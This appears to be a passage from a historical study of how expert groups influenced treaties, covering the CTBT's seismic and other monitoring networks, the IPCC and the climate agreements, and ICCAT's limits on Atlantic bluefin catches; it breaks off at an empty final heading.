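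Ringdal (1996) reports in *Monitoring a CTBT* that after a year, 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. The centre was designed to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system, and it issued its bulletins on time. In regions with as many stations as planned, the network detected and located events about as well as theory predicted. Ringdal expected the same elsewhere once the missing stations joined, but had no observations to confirm it.

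Ringdal had an interest in the group's success, but he also reported problems. Recruiting countries had taken much longer than expected, and some needed foreign money or equipment. Some communication links were inadequate, and the centre needed backup equipment to reach the required reliability of 99 per cent. The planners wanted to locate each event on land to within 1,000 square kilometres, which would take much more calibration.

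### From volunteers to a list of names

The treaty's protocol provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. An annex gives each station's host country, name, coordinates and type.

| | Primary stations | Auxiliary stations |
|---|---|---|
| The group's general concept | about 50 | 100–150 |
| Plan for the third test, August 1994 | 58 | 93 |
| Taking part in January 1996 | 42 | 85 |
| Treaty, September 1996 | 50 | 120 |

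The verification working group of the conference's test-ban committee was responsible for choosing the stations, and technical experts took part as members of national delegations. The British seismologist Peter Marshall coordinated their work on the monitoring system. They kept the two levels of station and the single centre, and reused many of the sites. Ringdal compared maps of the test network and the network then proposed for the treaty, and found that most of the proposed primary stations were already taking part in the test. This is strong evidence that the experts influenced the drafting, since they had supplied the structure as well as many of the entries in the list.

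The two networks differed mainly in coverage. The test relied on stations that countries volunteered, and its auxiliary stations were spread much less evenly than those in the treaty proposal. A treaty could fill the gaps because it could oblige countries to host stations and pay for new ones. The treaty also has fewer primary stations and more auxiliary ones than the test plan. Cost probably contributed, because the treaty organisation pays to run primary stations, whereas host governments pay most of the running costs of auxiliary ones.

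Seismologists could recommend a quiet site, but a station also needed a willing host. When India turned against the draft treaty in 1996, it withdrew the stations it had been expected to provide. The annex still lists the host and location of one primary station as "to be determined".

### Three networks without a standing group

Seismometers are poor at detecting explosions high in the air, and they cannot prove that an underground explosion was nuclear, since a large chemical explosion produces similar waves. The negotiators therefore wanted three more networks. The experts on these networks had no standing group, so they had to specify them during the talks, without the two decades of joint trials that the seismologists had.

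| Network | What it records | Facilities in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | vibrations in the ground | 170 stations |
| Hydroacoustic | sound in the oceans | 11 stations |
| Infrasound | very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 stations |
| Radionuclide | radioactive particles and gases | 80 stations and 16 laboratories |

The numbers of stations differ partly for physical reasons. Sound can cross an ocean through a deep layer of water with little loss, so 11 hydroacoustic stations are enough. Six use underwater microphones, and the other five use seismometers, mostly on islands, to record the sound after it has passed into the ground. Infrasound stations are laid out like seismic arrays, with several pressure sensors in place of seismometers.

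The radionuclide network has less in common with the seismic one. Its stations draw air through filters and measure the radioactivity of what they catch. A cloud may take days or weeks to arrive, so analysts use weather models to trace the air back to possible sources. Filters do not catch xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground explosion. When the treaty enters into force, 40 of the 80 stations must therefore also have equipment for detecting such gases. The parties are to decide later how to extend gas detection to the other 40.

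All four networks send their data to one centre under common technical standards, as the seismologists had planned. The prototype centre in Arlington helped show that this was practical. It began with seismic data alone and later received data from the other three kinds of station, more than 200 facilities in all, according to Console. It operated until February 2000, and its software went to the treaty's data centre in Vienna in stages until 2002.

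Negotiators also discussed using satellites and electromagnetic-pulse sensors to detect nuclear explosions. They left both out of the monitoring system, and the treaty commits the parties only to examining their potential.

### Who judges an event and who can change the list

The data centre gives every party its recordings and bulletins, but it may not announce that a government has carried out a nuclear test. The protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to states. The centre may screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear, and a second annex lists measurements it may use, including depth, first movement and surface waves. The seismologists' work on identification thus entered the treaty.

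This division of work resembles the one the experts had adopted for themselves. It suits governments that do not want an international official to decide when they must respond to a violation. It also favours countries with their own seismologists, because a small country that receives a bulletin may have no one who can check it.

The drafters expected the technical details to need revision and wrote a simpler procedure for it. For an ordinary amendment, no party may vote against it, and every party that voted for it must then ratify it. A technical change works as follows:

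1. A party sends its proposal to the organisation's director-general, who evaluates it.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, recommends whether to adopt it.
3. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If a party does object, the next conference of all the parties decides, if necessary by a two-thirds majority.

An objection therefore sends the change to the conference, whereas under the whaling convention an objection exempted the country that made it. The parties can use this procedure to move a station or change the number of stations if the states directly affected agree, so the experts' successors can adjust the four networks fairly easily. Adding a new monitoring technology requires an ordinary amendment, which any one government can block.

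### How small an explosion to ban

The treaty's drafters banned "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no minimum yield, and set no yield that the network must be able to detect. Unlike the experts of 1958, they did not have to choose the smallest explosion that mattered.

The nuclear powers had wanted exceptions to the ban. According to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), in 1995 Britain and France withdrew a proposal to allow tests for the safety of weapons, and the United States and France committed themselves to a ban at zero yield. Johnson reported on the talks from Geneva and had earlier campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace. China wanted to allow explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, until the negotiators reached a compromise in 1996. The treaty bans peaceful explosions too, but lets a later review conference consider permitting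 them by consensus.

Scientists did influence part of this decision. That summer JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, had reported that the United States could keep confidence in its existing weapons without very small tests. This advice came from people who knew about weapons and concerned what the country needed from testing. Seismologists could only warn that nobody would reliably detect the smallest explosions. Governments accepted this limit on detection because a threshold would have caused other problems, including disputes over whether a detected explosion was just above or below it.

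### Intelligence, inspections and votes

A few countries, above all the United States, had their own satellites and seismic stations and wanted to use the data from them to request inspections. China and Pakistan, among others, feared that powerful states would use intelligence selectively to demand access to sensitive sites. The treaty allows a country to base a request on data from the international monitoring network, on national information obtained in keeping with international law, or on both. The quality of the network affected the argument because better shared data would make countries less dependent on American intelligence, but it could not settle whether they should trust that intelligence.

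Technical advice had more influence on how an inspection works. Aftershocks from an underground explosion die away and some radioactive gases decay within weeks, so inspectors need to arrive quickly. The Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on a request, and the team should reach the country within six days of the request. The inspection area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres, which is also the seismologists' target for locating an event. The match is practical because a larger error could leave the explosion outside the area inspectors may search.

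Governments bargained over how many of the Council's 51 members had to approve an inspection. The chairman's draft required a simple majority, or 26 votes, while China wanted two thirds, or 34. The final text requires 30, halfway between the two. Better seismometers might reduce the number of doubtful events, but governments would still have to weigh the risk of an undetected test against the risk of a needless search. Negotiators had failed to settle the same disagreement in the early 1960s.

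### The list of 44 states

The treaty enters into force only after 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. The annex lists the states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament in June 1996, took part in its work that year and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The agency had not compiled these technical tables to show which states' participation a test ban required.

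Britain, Russia and China wanted the treaty to bind India, Pakistan and Israel as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. Basing the list on reactors included all eight without singling them out, but it also gave 36 other countries a veto over the treaty's entry into force. India objected to its ratification being a condition and complained that the draft did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date.

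The conference could adopt a treaty only by consensus, and the talks ended in August without consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September. IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, recounts this in *30 years later* (2026) and calls it an unusual ending for a multilateral disarmament treaty. The vote allowed the treaty to be adopted despite India's refusal to accept the text, but India stayed on the list of 44 states.

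### A working network for a treaty not in force

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). Nine of the 44 ratifications required for the treaty to enter into force were still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed; and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. In late 2025, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

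A preparatory commission in Vienna has built most of the monitoring system. In Chernenko's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the commission's head, Robert Floyd, said the system was more than 90 per cent complete. Russia still runs its 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna. About 20 stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the system was then only 60 per cent complete, according to a preface to Johnson's book by Tibor Tóth, who headed the commission at the time.

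This record supports the experts' claim that their design would work. It also shows which parts of the treaty can operate on cooperation alone and which need legal force. Governments can share data while they disagree about ratification, but nobody can order an inspection until the treaty enters into force. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries held a practice inspection in Namibia, with some playing the inspected state. The monitoring system also depends on continued funding. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reports that the European Union was worried about a budget that would not rise with inflation and asked countries in arrears to pay.

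### A similar group for nuclear disarmament

Brazil and Norway have used the seismologists' group as a model for a body on the harder problem of verifying that a country has dismantled its nuclear weapons. The idea is at least a decade old. VERTIC's *Defining a group of scientific experts for disarmament verification* (2017) describes two workshops on it, and governments discussed it in a UN expert group that reported in 2023.

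The proposal borrows the idea of starting technical work before governments are ready to negotiate, in a formal body that includes experts from countries with and without nuclear weapons. It also aims to train people from countries with little experience of the subject. But its sponsors said at a meeting in Vienna that the group would develop methods that future negotiators might use, rather than design a specific verification system, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024).

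This is a large omission. The seismologists did not know when a test ban would come, but they knew it would require a network to detect explosions, and they could test such a network on earthquakes. Disarmament experts do not know whether a future treaty will cover warheads, missiles or the material inside bombs. They also have to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing how it works, so they cannot give every country the raw measurements.

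Russia has objected that the work is premature, pointing out that the earlier expert group could not agree on whether to develop verification methods before negotiations or whether to create a permanent body. The seismologists' early work proved useful when talks finally began, which partly supports developing methods in advance. It is weaker evidence for a group without a particular treaty in view.

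Most governments supported the proposal anyway. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 164 to 1, with one abstention, for a resolution on the subject that asked for governments' views and arranged informal meetings (UN General Assembly, *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, 2024). A resolution to establish the group followed in 2025, with 170 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). By October 2026 the UN had named the group's 21 experts, according to PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire*.

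## The climate panel and the wording of the climate treaties, 1988–2026

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research on climate change for governments. Volunteer scientists write its reports, but its 195 members are states. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP created it in 1988, before any climate treaty existed. Negotiators later adopted its method of comparing greenhouse gases, and its findings influenced the aims of the 1992 and 2015 treaties. But no climate treaty bases a country's emission limit on the panel's findings.

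### Why governments wanted their own panel

In October 1985 scientists met in Villach, Austria, at a workshop sponsored by WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions. They attended as individuals and concluded that the next half-century or so would bring the greatest warming in human history. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes what followed. The sponsors set up an advisory group of six experts, two from each organisation, but gave it no money. One member found a foundation to pay for two workshops in 1987, in Villach and in Bellagio, Italy. These workshops led to a proposal to limit warming to 0.1 °C per decade. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

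Agrawala, who later worked for the panel, thinks the evidence could not support a single threshold for all natural and human systems. He adds that scientists had no special competence to decide how much warming people should tolerate.

By then the United States had proposed a different kind of body. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had written to the American secretary of state urging action. Federal agencies discussed his letter in 1986 but disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to *Origin and Design* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), the Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. As a compromise, the agencies recommended an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science, and WMO's executive council adopted the phrase in 1987.

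De Pryck and Hulme think the United States probably wanted more control over any move towards cutting emissions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* also cites the Reagan administration's fear that independent scientists would make more strong statements like those at the Toronto conference. That conference met a year after the WMO decision, so it cannot have prompted the American proposal, though it may have increased support for the idea.

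There was also a good argument for involving governments. The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, a member of the advisory group and later the panel's first chairman, said that many developing countries did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and officials. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 convention, believed that taking part in the panel had taught many officials about the problem and made them more ready to negotiate. If the Reagan administration hoped that involving governments would slow action, the plan partly backfired. The atmospheric scientist Michael Oppenheimer, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, attributed the panel's creation partly to "a miscalculation by the Reagan Administration".

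### Agreeing a summary line by line

Each full assessment has three main reports, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit emissions, followed by a synthesis. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) outlines how the panel reviews them. Experts comment on one draft, experts and governments on the next, and governments on the last. Delegates then meet the authors and agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers by consensus. The authors can refuse changes that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments accept those chapters as a whole rather than line by line.

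Line-by-line approval by governments makes the findings hard to disown, because a minister whose own delegation has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists. Governments do not have to approve the summaries of the ozone assessments in this way.

It is also slow, and a few governments can make the wording more cautious. The March 2023 meeting on the latest synthesis ran two days over. In Madrid in 1995, the authors' draft described an "appreciable" human influence on climate, but the meeting settled on "discernible" after long objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

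Sometimes governments remove material. The draft summary on limiting emissions included graphs that grouped countries by income, and governments deleted them in Berlin in April 2014. Several fast-growing countries had objected to the grouping, apparently because it might become a basis for new duties in the treaty governments were then negotiating. The graphs stayed in the longer technical summary, which governments do not edit line by line. Some authors regretted the loss of useful information, while others replied that any way of grouping countries has political implications.

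Governments also agree on the outline of each report before writing begins. After the session in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, the panel's vice-chair Diana Ürge-Vorsatz wrote that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in the working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025). Outsiders cannot easily tell who asked for such changes, because the panel's minutes do not name the speakers. In March 2026 Germany and France asked for fuller records. Saudi Arabia rejected the French proposal to include everything delegates said, and the panel put off approving the minutes of three sessions.

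### The objective of the 1992 convention

In its first assessment, completed in 1990, the panel calculated that carbon dioxide emissions from human activities would have to fall immediately by more than 60 per cent to keep the gas at its existing concentration. Carbon dioxide remains in the atmosphere for so long that its concentration would keep rising even if emissions stopped growing.

Article 2 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in May 1992, reflects this distinction. Its goal is to stabilise concentrations, rather than emissions, "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" ("anthropogenic" means caused by people). The 1990 assessment helped explain why concentrations were the right thing to stabilise, but the wording came largely from ministers, whose declaration at a world climate conference in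 November 1990 contained almost the same phrase.

Article 2 also says that governments should reach this level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, without threatening food production or halting economic development. Ministers had used very similar language at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in November 1989, before the panel had reported. The condition about ecosystems resembles the idea behind the Bellagio limit of 1987. The unofficial scientists may therefore have influenced this part of Article 2 at least as much as the official panel did.

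The convention included neither group's numbers. Article 2 does not define "dangerous", and Article 4 gives developed countries only a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. Meeting that aim would still have fallen far short of a 60 per cent cut. The United States had opposed binding targets.

The panel had also given governments somewhere to start bargaining. Its third working group, led by an American chairman, discussed policy responses and legal questions until formal negotiations opened in 1991. De Pryck and Hulme suggest that these discussions may have shielded the two groups assessing science and impacts from some political pressure.

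### Warming potentials in the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limits developed countries' combined emissions of six gases or groups of gases, so it needs a way to add them up. It uses global warming potentials, the weights relative to carbon dioxide that the Kigali Amendment later applied to HFCs. Article 5(3) requires parties to use the values "accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" and agreed at the Kyoto conference. Governments there chose the values in the panel's 1995 assessment for warming over 100 years. Methane's value was 21, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as

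1,000 × 21 = 21,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent

Capturing 1,000 tonnes of methane from landfills therefore helps a country meet its limit as much as cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 21,000 tonnes. This ratio depends heavily on the period chosen, because methane breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere.

| Source and period of the value | Methane's potential | 1,000 tonnes count as (tonnes of CO₂) |
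|---|---|---|
| 1995 assessment, 20 years | 56 | 56,000 |
| 1995 assessment, 100 years (used at Kyoto) | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1995 assessment, 500 years | 6.5 | 6,500 |
| 2007 assessment, 100 years | 25 | 25,000 |

Scientists calculated all these values, but they could not determine whether warming over the next 20 years mattered more than warming over the next 500, so governments had to choose. Governments also decided that a revised value would apply only to commitment periods adopted after the revision, so that a new estimate could not change a country's obligations partway through a period. Parties therefore used 21 for the first period, 2008–2012, and 25 for the second, 2013–2020.

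This is the panel's clearest influence on the drafting of a climate treaty. As with the ozone depletion potentials, however, the experts supplied only the weights. Governments bargained over the limits, and none of the cuts they accepted came from the panel: 8 per cent from 1990 levels for the European Community, 7 per cent for the United States and 6 per cent for Japan.

### How 1.5 °C reached the Paris Agreement

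The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to hold warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels and commits its parties to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. The Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) correctly credits the panel's findings with contributing to the 1.5 °C commitment, but the number had entered the negotiations several years earlier.

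By 2009, the Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group of low-lying and island countries, was demanding that warming be limited to 1.5 °C. Its members feared for their coasts, fresh water and coral reefs. Their demand drew on scientific advice, but it was also a judgment about how much loss their countries should have to accept. Larger countries preferred a limit of 2 °C. In 2010, governments adopted the 2 °C goal and agreed to review it by 2015 and consider changing it to 1.5 °C.

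As part of this review, more than 70 experts, including some who had helped write the panel's reports, answered governments' questions in a series of meetings between 2013 and 2015 called the structured expert dialogue. The dialogue's final report rejected the idea that warming of up to 2 °C was safe. It recommended treating 2 °C as an upper limit, a "defence line", and keeping warming as far below it as possible. It also acknowledged that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust, partly because few researchers had modelled how to limit warming to that level.

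Governments had already written 1.5 °C into the terms of the review, so the experts did not introduce the figure. The experts had more influence on the phrase "well below" and on the statement, in the same sentence of the agreement, that 1.5 °C would "significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change". Without the dialogue, the small island states and their allies would probably still have secured some mention of 1.5 °C, but opponents would have found it easier to argue that 2 °C was good enough.

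### A report requested after the agreement

At the same Paris conference, governments asked the panel for a report on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and how to stay within that limit. The panel approved the report in October 2018, nearly three years after governments had adopted the number. The request also influenced research by giving scientists a reason to study a limit that few of them had modelled.

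*Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, the panel's 2018 special report, found that most ways of keeping warming to that level, with little or no overshoot, required carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and to reach net zero around 2050. (At net zero, people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.) In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the annual climate conference "welcome" the report, although the panel's member governments had approved its summary two months earlier. Line-by-line approval had made the findings harder to dispute, but it did not oblige those governments to endorse their use in negotiations. Both emissions figures nevertheless appeared in the decision that governments adopted at Glasgow in 2021, so research prompted by the politicians' 1.5 °C goal supplied numbers for a later political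 text.

### Why countries have no science-based limits

The Glasgow figures apply to the whole world. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own emissions target and does not have to meet it. Even if governments carried out all their current pledges, the world would warm by about 2.6 °C this century, according to UNEP estimates quoted in *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), a Bianet opinion article by a long-standing participant in the panel's work.

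The panel once came close to providing targets for groups of countries. Its 2007 assessment included a range of emissions cuts for developed countries, 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, consistent with a low level of warming. At the climate conference in Bali that December, the United States opposed putting the range in the text, and negotiators instead added a footnote citing the relevant pages of the assessment. Business Standard's *Energy security trumps climate action at COP31* (2026) reports that a Kenyan diplomat at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 still complained that rich countries had not delivered the cuts "the science required of them". The complaint overstates the role of science, because the range came from studies that divided the effort between countries according to various ideas of fairness.

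Researchers can estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before it reaches a given temperature, but they cannot determine each country's share from physics. In Antalya, a Saudi delegate argued that four fifths of the carbon budget for 1.5 °C was gone and that the rest belonged to countries that had not yet used their share. India's environment minister called fair access to the remainder non-negotiable. The governments also say that the panel's reports neglect this question. India's representative on the panel, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, objects that its models give too little weight to rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop. The panel aims to be "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive", so its authors could not settle the matter by recommending national limits.

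Economic interests are at least as important. Chemical companies could replace most CFCs at a moderate cost, but the world gets most of its energy from fossil fuels, and some governments depend on the income from them. American politics also influenced the design of the Paris Agreement, since the Senate would almost certainly have rejected binding emission limits. The climate talks also work by consensus. In Antalya, Russia and a group that included India, China and Saudi Arabia refused to have fossil fuels mentioned in the main text, and the European Union rejected a text that left them out.

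The panel's findings became much firmer after Kyoto, yet governments moved from binding limits for developed countries to targets that each country sets for itself. A lack of scientific knowledge therefore explains little of how the treaties changed.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Since 2024 the panel has been unable to agree when to publish its seventh assessment, though such decisions usually took minutes in the past. The scientists leading the work want to finish all three main reports in 2028. Governments could then use them that November, when they are due to complete the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement.

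Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several other countries want the reports on impacts and on limiting emissions to come out in 2029. They argue that scientists and officials in poorer countries need more time to contribute and review drafts, and that the panel should not organise its work around a political meeting. Kenya's representative has also warned that a rushed process would exclude people. But the least developed countries as a group want the reports in time for the stocktake, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions Ahead of Next Global* (2026). Supporters of the earlier dates suspect major oil producers of trying to avoid pressure to cut emissions, which Russia's economy ministry calls a misrepresentation. The concern about workload is reasonable, but it may also suit governments that do not want the findings in 2028.

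At Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Two would deliver all three reports by October 2028, and two would leave one or both of the later reports until 2029. Even under the faster timetables, only the physical science report would arrive before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, though the other two reports could still inform the political decisions in November. The delegates chose none of the four timetables, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session.

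The panel's money was also running out. The United States had contributed an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden but gave nothing in the first half of 2025, according to Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya*. The United States had been the panel's largest funder, and it left the panel in January 2026. The panel considered holding more meetings online and spending less on translation, although many of the members asking for a slower timetable also wanted wider participation. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, has said other science-policy bodies copy the panel's procedures. Some bodies that assess AI have also borrowed from its design.

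In early December 2026 the members met online and agreed a budget for 2027, which allowed work on the reports to continue. They again postponed the decision on the timetable, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026). Skea had told Carbon Brief in April that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

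## Fisheries commissions and catch limits above scientific advice, 1966–2026

Fisheries commissions regularly receive a recommended catch limit from scientists and then vote on one, whereas no climate treaty sets a country's limit from scientists' findings. The limit, called a total allowable catch, is the most that all of a commission's members together may take from a stock in a season or year. For 2007, the Atlantic tuna commission set the limit for eastern bluefin at almost twice its scientists' figure, and fleets caught about twice that limit. Since then, several commissions have tried agreeing on a formula for the limit before they know what number it will give.

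### From a stock assessment to a catch limit

A stock is a population of fish that scientists assess as a unit. The usual path from data to limit has five steps:

1. Governments report how much their boats caught, how large the fish were and how long the boats fished.
2. Scientists use catch rates or surveys to estimate whether the stock is growing or shrinking.
3. They fit a model to these data and compare the stock with the size that would support the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch that it can bear indefinitely.
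4. They project the stock forward under several possible catches. A table might show, for instance, that 15,000 tonnes a year gives a 60 per cent chance of recovery by a certain date, and 25,000 tonnes only 30 per cent.
5. A scientific committee agrees on its advice. The commissioners then choose a limit and divide it into national quotas.

Commissioners have a legitimate choice at the fifth step, because science cannot determine how much risk of failure is acceptable. They can pick the top of any range the committee offers and still follow the advice. They depart from the advice if they choose a number outside the range, delay a cut, or exempt some boats.

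Rules on unused quota can also raise the permitted catch in a given year. In November 2026 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) set the yearly limit for albacore at 50,000 tonnes. Spain's share is 23,663.9 tonnes, but it can add 5,590.6 tonnes left over from earlier seasons, according to Orain's *Eusko Jaurlaritzak positibotzat jo du ICCATek adostutako hegaluzearen eta atun mojaren kuoten* (2026). This does little harm if the uncaught fish are still in the sea, but scientists have to account for the extra catch.

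### What the conventions require

The fisheries conventions all require commissions to use science, in slightly different words. Their rules on voting and objections vary much more.

| Convention | Duty to use science | How members decide | Can a member opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic tunas, 1966 | measures "on the basis of scientific evidence" | majority vote, though members normally seek consensus | yes, by objecting in time |
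| Antarctic marine life, 1980 | "best scientific evidence available" | consensus | yes, within 90 days |
| Southern bluefin tuna, 1993 | "full account" of the scientific committee's advice | unanimous vote | no |
| Western and central Pacific tunas, 2000 | "best scientific evidence available" | consensus on quotas; large majorities can decide many other matters | no, but it can ask a panel to review a decision |

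None of these phrases obliges a commission to adopt the catch limit that scientists recommend. ICCAT also has an objection procedure similar to the one in the whaling convention. According to ICCAT, its measures of November 2025, for example, were to enter into force on 18 June 2026 if no member objected.

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 is more demanding. It applies to stocks that migrate long distances or cross the boundary between national waters and the high seas. Article 6 requires its parties to be more cautious when information is uncertain. It also rules out the argument that governments should wait for better data before they cut catches, because a lack of adequate science "shall not be used as a reason for postponing or failing to take" conservation measures.

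The agreement also requires governments to set two kinds of reference point for each stock. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Many UN Members Fall Short in Follow-Through on Fisheries Commitments* (2016) describes a target as the ideal level of fishing and a limit as the point beyond which fishing is no longer sustainable. Under an annex, the fishing rate that produces the maximum sustainable yield is a minimum standard for the limit, whereas older treaties treated that yield as the goal. If a stock crosses its limit, the parties must act without delay to restore it.

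However, the agreement lets the commissions set the numbers. Pew, which campaigns for stronger protection, found that few had adopted reference points by 2016 and that some of the interim ones were inconsistent with sustainable fishing.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna, 2006–2010

Atlantic bluefin are large, valuable fish, and Japan buys much of the catch for sushi and sashimi. ICCAT manages them as two stocks. The much larger eastern stock spawns in the Mediterranean. From the late 1990s, companies there increasingly towed netted tuna alive to cages and fattened them for months before sale. Inspectors found it hard to count or weigh the fish when they were caught, which made catches easier to misreport.

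ICCAT had capped the eastern catch at 32,000 tonnes a year for 2003–2006, but its scientists estimated that the fleets were taking 50,000 tonnes or more. Their *Report of the 2006 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Session* (2007) explains that they also estimated the catch from the fleets' capacity because they had so little confidence in the Mediterranean catch figures. They warned that the stock might collapse and advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes.

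That November the United States proposed a limit of 15,000 tonnes and a ban on bluefin fishing throughout the Mediterranean in June, the peak spawning month. The European Community proposed 29,500 tonnes for 2007, falling to 25,500 by 2010. The members adopted the European numbers in a 15-year recovery plan (ICCAT 2006). Its preamble includes the scientists' warning of a possible collapse and their call for "substantial reductions" in catch. But the plan let purse seiners, the boats that surround whole schools with a net, keep fishing until the end of June. It also let countries carry over up to half of their unused quota from 2005 or 2006.

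The scientists did influence other parts of the plan. The plan raised the general minimum weight to 30 kg, with exceptions, to protect young fish, and required the scientists to report on progress in 2008 and every two years after that.

| Year | Scientists' advice (tonnes) | Limit (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | last assessment in 2002 | 32,000 | 50,000 or more, estimated |
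| 2007 | about 15,000 | 29,500 | about 61,000, estimated |
| 2008 | about 15,000 | 28,500 | about 24,000, reported |
| 2009 | 8,500–15,000 | 22,000 | about 20,000, reported |
| 2010 | 8,500–15,000 | 13,500 | about 11,000, reported |

The catches for 2008–2010 are governments' own figures, so they are not directly comparable with the scientists' estimates for the earlier years. Controls had improved by then, but campaigners who compared the figures with trade records thought fleets were still catching much more than they reported.

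In 2008 ICCAT asked three outside experts from Australia, Japan and Canada to review its performance. They wrote that many people regarded its members' management of bluefin as "an international disgrace" and recommended suspending the eastern fishery until members complied with the rules. They thought the commission's basic approach was reasonably sound and mainly blamed the governments for failing to apply it.

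The scientists also reassessed the stock that year. ICCAT (2008) reports that the recovery plan would miss its goals if governments enforced it imperfectly or if fewer young fish joined the shrinking stock. EUobserver's *Tuna campaigners blame EU for unsustainable quota* (2008) reported that the members, meeting at Marrakech in November, still set a catch limit of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, far above the recommended range. They agreed on 19,950 tonnes for 2010, according to EUbusiness (2008).

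Monaco then proposed banning all international commercial trade in Atlantic bluefin tuna under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species. While the proposal was pending, ICCAT members met in Recife, Brazil, in November 2009. They could not agree to stop the fishery, but they lowered the 2010 limit to 13,500 tonnes (RTTNews' *ICCAT slashes Atlantic blue fin tuna fishing quota*). This was the first limit since the 2006 warning to fall within the scientists' range.

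The trade ban failed at Doha in March 2010, with 20 votes in favour, 68 against and 30 abstentions. Japan led the opposition, and many governments argued that fishing should remain the responsibility of the tuna commission, ICCAT. The threat of a ban probably contributed to the cut at Recife, since the advice had not become stricter. It cannot fully explain the next cut, to 12,900 tonnes for 2011, which ICCAT made after the threat had receded.

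### Recovery and the newest limits

ICCAT kept the limit below 13,500 tonnes until 2014, then raised it as the assessments improved. It reached 36,000 tonnes in 2020 and 40,570 in 2023. In November 2025 the members raised it by 19.3 per cent to 48,403 tonnes a year for 2026–2028 (ICCAT 2025), about 50 per cent above the 2006 limit. At the annual session in November 2026, the members dealt mainly with other species and raised the bigeye limit from 73,011 to 85,000 tonnes.

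The International Union for Conservation of Nature now lists Atlantic bluefin as a species of least concern. Masa's *Bluefin tuna quota* reported that Spain's fisheries ministry cited a "significant recovery" when it allowed boats 233 tonnes of accidental catch in August 2026. Lower catches, the higher minimum weight and better enforcement all contributed. Because several good years for young fish also helped, the recovery does not prove that 15,000 tonnes was exactly the right figure in 2006, but it does suggest that a deep cut was worth making, since the fleets gave up some catch for a few years and can now take much more.

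### Counting how often governments follow advice

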